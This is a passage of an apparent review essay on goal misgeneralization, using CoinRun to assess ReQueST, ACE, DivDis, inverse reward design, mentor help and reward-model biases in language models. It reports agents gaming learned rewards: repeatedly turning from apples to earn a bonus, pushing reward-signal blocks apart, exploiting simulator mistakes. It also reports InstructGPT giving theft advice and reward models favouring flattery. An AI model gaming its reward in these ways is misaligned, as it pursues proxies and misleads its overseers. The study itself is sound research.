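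ReQueST also corrected an error similar to the one in CoinRun. The first demonstrations led up and to the right into the goal, and the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction was also good. The first clips with high predicted reward were therefore in the upper right corner, far past the goal. The simulated judge labelled them neutral, and later clips with high predicted reward were in the goal region. Reward models trained on real behaviour did not correct this error.

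The set-up made this success easy. A state was a pair of coordinates, so the program could produce any point in the square without having seen it. Each query was a single move from the starting corner to a point of the program's choice, although a real move covers at most a hundredth of the square's width. Reddy and colleagues describe the task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should work best and λ = ∞ should fail. The reward model also learned from labels for points picked at random from the whole square, but more slowly, so much of the benefit came from leaving the visited states.

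The agent could also have walked to the trap in training, given a reason to, whereas it cannot reach a mid-level coin on ordinary CoinRun levels because there isn't one. The digit test is closer to CoinRun in this respect, because a network trained only on real images of 5 to 9 never encounters a 3. ReQueST generated images, a program labelled the digits in them, and the resulting classifier did much better on 0 to 4 than one trained on labelled real images from the training set.

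However, according to a footnote, the generator had been trained on images of all ten digits, so it could draw the missing ones. The equivalent in CoinRun would be a generator trained on images of coins all over the level, with only the labels missing. The digit test therefore shows that generated examples can make up for missing labels, but not that a generator can produce kinds of images absent from its training data.

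In the car race, ReQueST did better than labels for real driving mainly because the real driving rarely left the road. Leaving out the clips with low predicted reward hurt performance most. When the program generated the opening picture itself, the clips were incomprehensible even with a high λ, so Reddy and colleagues started each clip from a real picture recorded in training. This would be a serious restriction in CoinRun, because a real picture from an ordinary level either shows the coin in its usual place or doesn't show it, and an accurate model of the game would never move the coin.

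Hypothetical queries do not always improve the reward model. When Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation and digit reward models under the original training conditions, those trained with ReQueST did no better than those trained on labels for real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

### Real people in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used paid contractors instead of simulated judges. Their agent sees a 3D arena in first person and eats apples by getting close to them. Two apples are in the open and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

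Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arenas, with instructions to go everywhere, look at everything from many angles and avoid falling. The generative model learned from about 15,000 of their recordings. The contractors spent another ten hours, about 6% of the total human time, judging the generated clips. They gave their judgements as reward sketches, curves drawn under the video that rise as the agent approaches an apple and drop to the minimum when it gets too close to the edge. They sketched 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 clips that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

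Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of them were caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring. The finished agent ate about two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

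Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new generator and collected new sketches. The agent was about as safe as before. Contractors had marked closeness to the edge as bad, and a generator trained without falls could still show the agent close to the edge. A generator may therefore not need to produce the critical situation if it can produce a similar one that teaches the same thing. For CoinRun, a coin a short way from the wall might be enough. When the game supplied the reward, Shah and colleagues' agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training on levels where the coin was always in the rightmost 20%.

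The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the best plan was to walk up to one and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had just eaten the apple. But the agent sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, and could do this repeatedly. More careful sketching would not have helped, because contractors were instructed to draw zero when no apple was visible, so the rule could not distinguish an eaten apple from one that was out of view.

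The experiment shows that hypothetical queries can work with real people, but it did not test a misspecified environment. The positions of the two open apples and the colours of the walls and floor varied throughout, and the agent was deployed in the same kinds of arena.

Another version of the task does illustrate the value of decoupled feedback. The game reported rewards through the distance between two blocks, and the standard agent pushed the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST's reward model learned from clips that people judged outside the arena, so moving the blocks couldn't affect it. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task.

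### The cost and realism of generated clips

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ran ReQueST on the car race with a real user. Generating each 50-step clip took more than three minutes. The best reward model needed 75 clips, so the user would have had to wait about four hours, besides spending 100 minutes labelling.

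Letting the person drive inside the learned simulator, often called a world model, was quicker. Ten 30-second drives provided all the clips, which were more varied than ReQueST's. The cars also scored higher on average, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). Asking people to compare clips instead of labelling single steps improved the driving further. Many clips were still hard to judge. When two people went through the same 600 comparisons, both skipped 172 of them, partly because the simulator had hallucinated objects.

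A person using the simulator can think of unusual actions, but can only try them in places the simulator can generate. If the simulator had learned from ordinary CoinRun levels, the person would most likely find the coin beside the wall every time.

Kazantzidis and colleagues found a similar limit when they changed how the race looked. The car still drove well when only the road or only the grass had a new colour, but much worse when both did. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with the road and green with the grass. Nothing in the recordings distinguished being on the road from being on something grey. One remedy they suggest is to vary colours, textures and lighting in the recordings from the start, but this works only for the kinds of variation someone has thought of.

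ReQueST measures realism with log p(τ), which is low for any trajectory that is unlikely given the recordings, whereas a person would call a clip realistic if it obeys the rules of the world. A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level breaks no rules, but a model trained on ordinary levels would give it a very low probability.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two generated clips is more physically plausible and using their answers to correct the simulator. If people instead judge only success, they may prefer a clip in which a character passes through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps to one in which it goes around the wall and takes seven. The reward model would then learn to value an impossible move.

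This kind of correction takes many comparisons. When a simulator learned the rules of small puzzle games from comparisons alone, it needed about a million to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded moves. Repairing an existing simulator took far fewer. With 1,600 comparisons aimed at the places where it was least certain, its accuracy in mazes of 100 squares rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program made the comparisons, so more could be needed with real people.

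A simulator can also reduce the number of comparisons people must make while staying close to the recorded data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that asks people to compare simulated behaviours that might be optimal. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the method needed 225 comparisons to reach a set standard, while choosing the most uncertain pairs from recorded cases took 642. It is designed to avoid situations that the recordings don't cover, and its guarantee depends on how well they cover the best policy. This caution makes sense in a hospital, where a simulator's prediction about an unfamiliar treatment could be dangerously wrong. In CoinRun, it would rule out the clips that could distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the end of the level.

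### What the method would need in CoinRun

Nobody appears to have published a test of hypothetical queries on the version of CoinRun where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Such a test would need a generator that can place the coin elsewhere, a person who can tell what happened in the clip, and an agent that uses the corrected reward on levels where reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are different goals.

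The generator is the hardest part to supply. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) trains simulators of CoinRun on recordings of a random agent and of a trained one. But if every coin is beside the wall, the recordings can't show a coin anywhere else, and the simulator might treat the coin and the wall as a single object and draw them together.

ReQueST's scores would give little help in finding the right clip. Suppose all the reward models have learned the proxy weights from the two-weight model, 0 for the coin and 4 for the end. Their predictions match for every clip, so the uncertainty score can't distinguish between clips. A clip of the character reaching an empty right-hand end has a predicted reward of 4, the same as a clip in which it also takes the coin. The realism term would then rank the clip with the coin higher, because every successful run in the recordings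 includes a coin. The novelty score could reverse that ranking, but it would also favour any other unfamiliar picture.

One possible change is to drop the penalty for an unusual opening state and keep it for the later steps. Up to a constant, log p(τ) is the log probability of the opening state plus those of the later steps, and the coin's position is part of the opening state. The change would therefore allow a strange level but still require the character to move by the normal rules. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) separates the two in a similar way. Its method picks a new starting state for each query, runs the current controller and an alternative from there, and asks which result is better. In CoinRun, the new starting state would have to be a level with a moved coin.

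A designer could easily make such levels with the game's own level generator, which doesn't produce blurred coins or spurious walls. The levels don't have to cover every possible coin position. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a test in which unusual levels had the cheese only within a limited region around its normal corner. Regret-based training made more use of these levels, and in some cases the agents learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region. The game supplied the true reward here, and the designers already knew that the position of the cheese mattered.

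When designers don't know what to vary, a model with broader training might suggest changes. *PRIMT* (2025) uses a language model to change a key step in a behaviour so that the preference between the original and the altered version should be clear. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) includes tests with new objects, distracting objects and different table backgrounds. If a model were trained on many platform games, its training data would probably include coins in the middle of levels. It is an open question whether the model would suggest moving this coin, out of everything in the picture that it could change.

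Comparing clips is easy for a person if the picture is clear. In the two-weight model, three comparisons of a coin-only clip with an end-only clip were enough to overturn the proxy. But Rahtz and colleagues report that apples in their generated clips shimmered in and out of existence, and they told contractors to treat any apple they were unsure about as absent. A CoinRun coin is small, and if it faded just as the character ran past, a person might conclude that the character had collected it and give a label that supports the wrong goal.

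In all the ReQueST experiments with moving agents, the agents planned their actions, so a corrected reward model affected their behaviour immediately. A CoinRun planner would also need to predict correctly what happens when the character touches a coin in mid-level. Planning can be slow. Rahtz and colleagues' agent needed about 15 minutes on 50 machines to play a 15-second episode. The alternative to planning is to train an ordinary policy on levels with moved coins.

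This training could take place inside a simulator. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robots in a video model, and a vision-language model judges from the generated frames whether the robot has carried out its instruction. A policy trained this way may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), Quevedo, Liang and Yang found that their video model ranked policies correctly but overestimated the value of unfamiliar actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits, and describes a system that feeds the new policy's behaviour back into the simulator.

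If designers can build real CoinRun levels with the coin moved, they don't need hypothetical queries, because the game's own reward is correct in those levels and available without asking people. The queries are more useful when nobody can write the reward as a formula, or when the real situation is too dangerous to set up, such as a robot moving a spoon behind a patient's head.

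## Experiments in which people chose between goals or gave help

In the ReQueST experiments, people judged dozens or hundreds of generated clips, and the reward model had to learn the goal from their answers. If a program can first narrow the possible goals to two, a person may be able to identify the intended one with a single answer.

### One choice between two pictures

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They first trained an agent on the same number of ordinary levels, and for the same number of steps, as Langosco and colleagues had. This gave them examples of situations that earned a reward and ones that didn't. Each example contained the last two images, which together showed how the character was moving, and a grey bar whose shade indicated the agent's action.

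The agent then explored 50 levels in which the coin was placed at random. It moved mainly to the right and received no rewards. The program saved images from up to the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the training examples and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the one that showed success. Once the coin candidate was selected, the agent trained with it as the reward for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins.

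The final test used 50,000 new levels with moved coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that pursues both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the chosen candidate | 71.70% |

The first figure is high because a character that runs to the right hits many coins by accident. The standard agent scored only 3.63 percentage points above it, while the agent trained on the chosen candidate scored 16.20 points above it. There were also signs that the agent's goal had changed. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, whereas the ACE agent went back for the coin.

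The human choice accounts for only half of the improvement over the standard agent. The agent in the third row had no human input and maximised the average of the two candidates, which corresponds to weights of (2, 2) in the two-weight model. It scored 6.29 points more than the standard agent, and the human choice added another 6.28.

A choice between two pictures provides at most one bit of information, but the method also used images from 50 changed levels and further training on such levels. The researchers, who knew that the coin's position mattered, had supplied these levels. The levels contained situations that distinguished the candidates, and the person only had to say which candidate was right.

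Armstrong and colleagues do not report how well an agent performs after the same extra training with the true reward. This comparison would show whether the agent missed the remaining 28% of coins because of a flawed candidate or because it lacked the skill to reach them. With 50,000 test levels, chance variation in each percentage is about 0.2 points, but the results appear to come from one trained agent of each kind, and another training run might turn out differently.

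ACE is also proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it generates its candidates, so other researchers can't check how often it would find the right one. Two of the five authors were at the company Aligned AI. The result shows one choice can be enough in CoinRun once a program has found the right pair of candidates. The suggestion that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation" needs much more evidence than one game.

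### Finding candidates that disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of training photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both label all of these photographs correctly. Labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right, but ordinary training produces only one of them.

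The DivDis method trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which has to predict the training labels. Training also pushes the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled set of photographs towards statistical independence, and discourages each head from giving every photograph the same label. DivDis then picks the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, obtains their labels and keeps the head that gets most of them right.

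It might seem simpler to reward the heads for disagreeing. But a head that always gives the opposite answer to another head disagrees with it completely while relying on the same feature. DivDis therefore minimises the mutual information between the heads' answers a and b:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose four kinds of CoinRun picture are equally common, showing the character only at the coin, only at the end of the level, at both or at neither. One head detects the coin and another detects the end. Each combination of answers has a probability of 1/4, so the mutual information between the heads is zero. A coin head and its exact opposite have mutual information of log 2, or 0.69, the same as two identical heads.

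Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which, during training, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. Using labels to choose the better network of the ordinary pair raised accuracy only to 36.0%. Asking a person to choose between candidates is of little use if all the candidates have learned the same proxy. With good candidates, very few labels were enough, and DivDis with 4 labels beat two fine-tuning methods with 128.

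In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the vehicle was the intended feature. One label was enough to find the better head. Heat maps of the regions that influenced each head also showed, on a training picture, that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. In CoinRun, a person could perhaps choose between two candidates by checking whether a heat map highlighted the coin or the wall. The program would still need pictures from changed levels to make the heads differ.

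*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, creates the changed situations itself. It maintains a probability distribution over reward weights, samples several very different sets of weights, and works out the best behaviour under each in an imagined environment. It then selects the two behaviours whose comparison should reveal most about the weights. It also searches for an environment where the comparison is more informative, for example by moving objects on a table or changing the surface of a road.

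In the two-weight model, the information a comparison provides depends on the environment. Suppose the weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally likely. On an ordinary CoinRun level, both predict the same answer to every comparison, so the expected information is zero bits. On a level with a moved coin, comparing a coin-only clip with an end-only clip provides about 0.87 bits. The value is below one bit because, under the formula, people answer wrongly 1.8% of the time.

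In simulations and a user study, Tung and colleagues recovered rewards more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants reported less mental effort. Their program needs a list of features that may affect the reward and a list of things it may change in the environment. It could resolve the CoinRun ambiguity only if the second list included the coin's position.

### When the right goal is missing

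People can choose only from the candidate goals they are given. Langosco and colleagues found that "move right" described their agent's goal better than "move to the wall". If these were the only two candidates, either choice would confirm a proxy for the intended goal. Letting people answer "neither" would reveal the problem but wouldn't supply the intended goal.

A candidate can be missing because there are too few heads. Lee and colleagues normally used two, but more than two features may coincide in training. In a simple two-dimensional problem, 20 heads covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the data. Using 20 heads need not mean asking people many questions, since five yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish between 20 candidates. Ensuring that the heads cover the relevant possibilities is harder when the input is an image.

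The unlabelled data may also fail to separate the features. Fifty more ordinary CoinRun levels would not lead DivDis to produce one head for the coin and another for the end of the level. Even with suitable data, the result depends on what the network can detect. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that DivDis and a related method, D-BAT, are highly sensitive to the choice of network architecture and pretraining. If a network's features barely represent a small coin, none of its heads is likely to learn the coin as the goal.

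DivDis doesn't always beat simpler approaches either. On a set of celebrity portraits where the misleading feature was common but not universal, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while another method reached 81.1%. The researchers had tuned both methods using group labels. Generating diverse candidates is most useful when the training data leave the goal completely ambiguous.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

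A designer who writes a reward function has usually thought about particular situations and may not have considered others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the training environment. Their basic assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

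P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward that an agent would be expected to earn in the training environment by pursuing the stated reward. A larger β means the designer is better at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the stated one.

The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt to grass, but has forgotten that there might be lava. The training map contains no lava, so rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it lead to the same behaviour there, and the inference leaves the value of lava uncertain. On a map with lava, the program samples possible true rewards and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across the samples. This kept the robot off the lava in simple versions of the task, whereas a robot that took the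 stated reward literally often drove through it.

Another version is closer to CoinRun. Two sensors identify the terrain, and they always agree in training. On the test map, one sensor classifies some squares as the target while the other classifies them as grass. The stated reward relies on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot goes to a square that both sensors classify as the target.

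Applied to CoinRun, the method would make the program less certain about the right goal, even though the stated reward was correct, because any weights that sum to 4 would explain the designer's choice equally well on ordinary levels. On a level with a moved coin, the program would then hedge between the end of the level and the coin, much like the robust approach of Lazzati and Metelli.

A planning agent that trusted CoinRun's reward would do better than one that used inverse reward design. Inverse reward design is more useful when the reward itself is doubtful, such as when a reward model has learned from comparisons on ordinary levels. The agent would then treat the reward model as evidence about those levels only, and be cautious elsewhere.

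Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes a reasonable approximation to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that this set can differ from the set of rewards the designer could have stated. In the harder version of Lavaland, where the robot received 50 numerical readings per square instead of terrain labels, the method worked less well when the stated reward depended on a classifier that had never seen lava. The researchers expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be essential. A natural question would be whether the designer prefers a coin or an empty wall.

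### Naming the features that matter

People can also teach a program which features of a situation matter, instead of choosing between complete goals. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) use an input called a feature trace. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, a person moves the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. The program assumes that the feature's value falls throughout the movement, so each position should score higher than all later ones. The traces in one experiment averaged 31 positions, and a trace of that length provides 465 ordered pairs, though many are nearly redundant.

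About four expert traces were enough to teach simple features, such as height above a table, but more complex features needed more. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught features in a simulator, with ten traces each, and their results were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on features that experts had taught usually generalized better than rewards learned directly from demonstrations, but the advantage was less clear when novices had taught the features.

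A trace can have the same fault as the training environment. If a person moves the CoinRun character away from a coin at the right-hand end, the trace fits "distance from the coin" and "distance from the end" equally well. Bobu and colleagues had a similar problem with their robot. They found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together because of misleading correlations, so they trained on one or the other.

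Their program can also detect that a feature is missing and request it, but only if its existing features explain a person's behaviour poorly. If its only feature were reaching the end of the level, that feature could explain every successful run on ordinary CoinRun levels. The program would not request a feature for the coin until someone turned back to get one.

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) have people identify features that should not matter. Suppose a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs fails to fetch a glass one. The user demonstrates the task once. The program then finds the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as the user did, such as making the mug ceramic, and shows it to the user. If the user says the material is irrelevant, the program creates copies of the demonstration with other materials and trains the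 robot on them.

These altered scenes matter because people find it hard to diagnose a neural network's failures from its behaviour. In a pilot study without altered scenes, none of five participants identified the relevant features better than chance. In the main study of 20 people, the scenes made participants significantly more accurate in all three environments. When the changed feature mattered for the task, participants correctly rejected the proposed change 79% of the time.

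The method needs a list of features and a program that can edit them in an image, which limits the failures it can repair. In one test case, a navigation task, the goal was always in the bottom right corner during training but sometimes in the bottom left during testing, much like CoinRun's coin. The list covered objects and their colours but not their locations, so the correct response from users was that the cause was not on the list. Users could recognise such a failure, but the program couldn't use their answer to repair it.

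Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a person's demonstrations to work out which features the person taught well, which remain uncertain and which are irrelevant. Their program keeps its weight estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the uncertain ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then presents behaviours that differ in the uncertain features for the person to compare, with an explanation of which features to look at. In simulation, this way of setting the initial estimates beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the initial estimates and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further.

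In CoinRun, demonstrations on ordinary levels always reach both the coin and the end of the level, so they might seem to teach both features well, and the program would have no reason to ask about either. But Merker and colleagues use a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to a description of the task. Given the description "collect the coin", the language model might well rule out the end of the level, which could not be done from the demonstrations alone.

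### Asking for help during play

People can also help after deployment by taking over when the agent meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, which served as the expert in place of a human supervisor, on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and at any time step it could ask the expert to choose its move for that step.

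Five of the methods for deciding when to ask for help used the probabilities that the agent assigned to its possible moves. One, for example, had the agent ask when the probability of the most likely move was unusually low. The researchers set the thresholds using values recorded on ordinary levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile of those values led the agent to ask on about 20% of steps in levels with moved coins.

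Help improved the agent's results however often it asked. However, with these methods the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after the character had passed the coin, and rarely when the character met the coin. We would expect this from an agent that has learned to go right. A coin in mid-level gives such an agent no reason to ask for help, but reaching the wall without the level ending is unfamiliar, because in training the coin was at the wall and reaching it ended the level.

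Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those from training. It worked better on the agent's internal representation than on raw images, in which the coin covers few pixels. But asking for help at random times did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the five methods based on move probabilities. Random requests probably helped because many came before the character passed the coin, when the expert could still steer it to the coin.

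To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins. Both did far better than the other methods, but they learned from rewards that would not normally be available. The controller that saw the game image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

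Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The asking rates are indirect evidence for this, because the second controller might have failed to use information that was there. The coin also had some effect on Langosco and colleagues' agents. If the state represents the coin only weakly, the controller may be unable to use that information to decide when to ask, and repairing the policy by changing only its final layer would be harder.

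*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found similar difficulties in a larger study, which compared 23 methods in 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to ask an expert for help. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 15 environments, the policies did better when they received the raw observations than when they had only the agent's internal state or move probabilities. The experts were simulated. The CoinRun test changed the difficulty of the levels instead of the coin's position, so it measured help with a lack of skill more than help with a wrong goal.

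Asking for help has theoretical guarantees, but they depend on the agent recognising unfamiliar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The result is better when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary, safe conditions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this better result to agents that also have to earn rewards. The agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

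The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are and that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Its bound on total regret grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Reducing the bound on average regret per step tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. For comparison, a CoinRun image contains more than 12,000 numbers.

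The choice of similarity measure is an even bigger problem. Two CoinRun pictures that differ only in a small coin have almost identical pixels but may require opposite moves. A measure based on the agent's internal state could also rate them as similar if that state contains little information about the coin. To ask for help at the right moment, the agent needs a measure that is sensitive to the coin, and that sensitivity is much of what its training failed to teach it.

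### What each kind of input costs

The methods that need the least human effort often need the most preparation, so human effort is a poor guide to the total resources a method requires.

| Method | What people provide | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | One choice between two pictures | Changed levels and the right goal among two candidates |
| DivDis | One to 16 labels in most tests | Unlabelled data that separate the features |
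| Inverse reward design | A stated reward | A known training environment and a suitable set of possible rewards |
| Feature traces | About 4 to 10 traces per simple feature | Situations in which the feature varies separately |
| Altered scenes | One demonstration and a judgement of relevance | A list of features and an image editor |
| Help during play | A move whenever the agent asks | An available expert and a way to recognise unfamiliar situations |

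Help during play could require the most work from people. If an agent asks for help on 10% of steps, the expert has to make 100 moves in a 1,000-step level. The agent in the CoinRun experiment didn't learn from this help, so it would need just as much on the next level. Trinh and colleagues suggest making the interventions longer and having the agent learn from the expert's moves.

ACE required far less, but in CoinRun it had little practical advantage over training with the true reward, because the game itself can score levels with moved coins. Choosing between candidates is more attractive when new situations are easy to record but take a lot of work to judge. Lee and colleagues tested such a case with tissue images for detecting tumours, using about 456,000 labelled images and 600,000 unlabelled ones from a hospital not represented in the labelled set. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared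 with 86.7% for the best other method they considered. The designers didn't have to guess how the new hospital's images would differ, but they had to collect images there before they could correct the classifier.

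## Evidence from language models trained on human preferences

For a language model, a visited state is a prompt together with an answer the model has sampled. The prompt corresponds to a CoinRun level and the answer to the character's run through it. A situation can be missing from the feedback because no prompt describes it, or because the model never gives the answers that would distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Sampling more answers can help with the second problem, but the first requires new prompts. In an agentic task, where a model works through many steps using tools such as email or a file system, the state also includes everything the tools have returned.

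### Two early examples

Two examples from Shah and colleagues, both using models that are now long out of date, show how a failure like the one in CoinRun can occur in language models. In one, they gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. Every sample had included unknowns, so the samples were equally consistent with "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first". Gopher learned this pattern from its prompt, without any preference training.

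The other example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that it had trained mostly on innocent questions, where an informative answer is also helpful and harmless. But the people who compared its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the reward was wrong, and this is not an example of goal misgeneralization. It is often unclear what reward an answer would have received when the reward depends on human judgements of text, whereas anyone can check that CoinRun never rewarded reaching an empty wall.

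### Which answers the comparisons cover

Theoretical work on preference training for language models has mostly dealt with missing answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared the usual method, in which a policy trains on a reward model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats

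β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

as the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the model before preference training, and β is a constant.

Suppose π_ref gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C, and people like A and B equally. A policy that gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time fits the comparisons as well as π_ref does, because the comparisons constrain only the relative probability of A and B. C could be good or bad, since nobody has judged it. Song and colleagues use a similar three-answer case to prove that DPO has no performance guarantee unless π_ref covers every answer that a candidate policy might give.

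The usual method needs less coverage. The policy generates new answers during training and is penalized for moving away from π_ref, with the penalty measured on those answers. As long as the reward model's scores are bounded, this penalty keeps the policy from giving answers that π_ref never gives. The policy's regret is then at most proportional to a coverage factor times the square root of the reward model's error. The coverage factor depends only on policies near π_ref, but it can still be exponentially large.

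Song and colleagues also added the penalty to DPO, using new, unlabelled answers. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for ordinary DPO. The penalty only keeps the policy close to familiar behaviour, so it would not stop a CoinRun agent from running to the right-hand end, and neither would the penalty in the robot experiments.

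Labelling the new answers brings a larger benefit. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which the current model answers prompts, an annotator compares the answers, and DPO updates the model. Each sufficiently large batch moves the model closer to the target policy, so the next batch covers the target's answers better. To reach an error of ε, the loop needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), whereas any method restricted to answers from the original model needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. For an ε of 0.01, these factors are about 5 and 10,000, though the number of comparisons also depends on the constants.

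This is a strong argument for continuing feedback, but the loop draws its prompts from the same distribution in every round. The theorem also assumes that the target policy's answers vary in every direction of the feature space. Runs through ordinary CoinRun levels do not vary this way.

### What reward models learn besides quality

In language data, the proxies are often features, such as length or formatting, that tend to accompany good answers. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined three datasets for training reward models that judge answers about images. The preferred answer was the longer one in 31.5% of pairs in the first dataset, 59.8% in the second and 67.8% in the third. A reward model trained on the first dataset could therefore learn to favour short answers, while one trained on either of the others could learn to favour long ones.

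In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness influence reward models. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each to show more of that feature. The language model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both answers in the final pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset.

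The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than guessing. In the list pairs, they preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, because people usually preferred the list too. A preference for a surface feature is therefore not always a mistake. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

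The training data partly explain why the reward models relied too heavily on these features. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. People still rejected the list in about a third of such pairs, so these data, unlike CoinRun's training levels, contained many examples that separated the feature from quality. Although the data contained evidence about the intended goal, the finite set of comparisons and the networks' inductive biases led the reward models to give the proxy too much weight.

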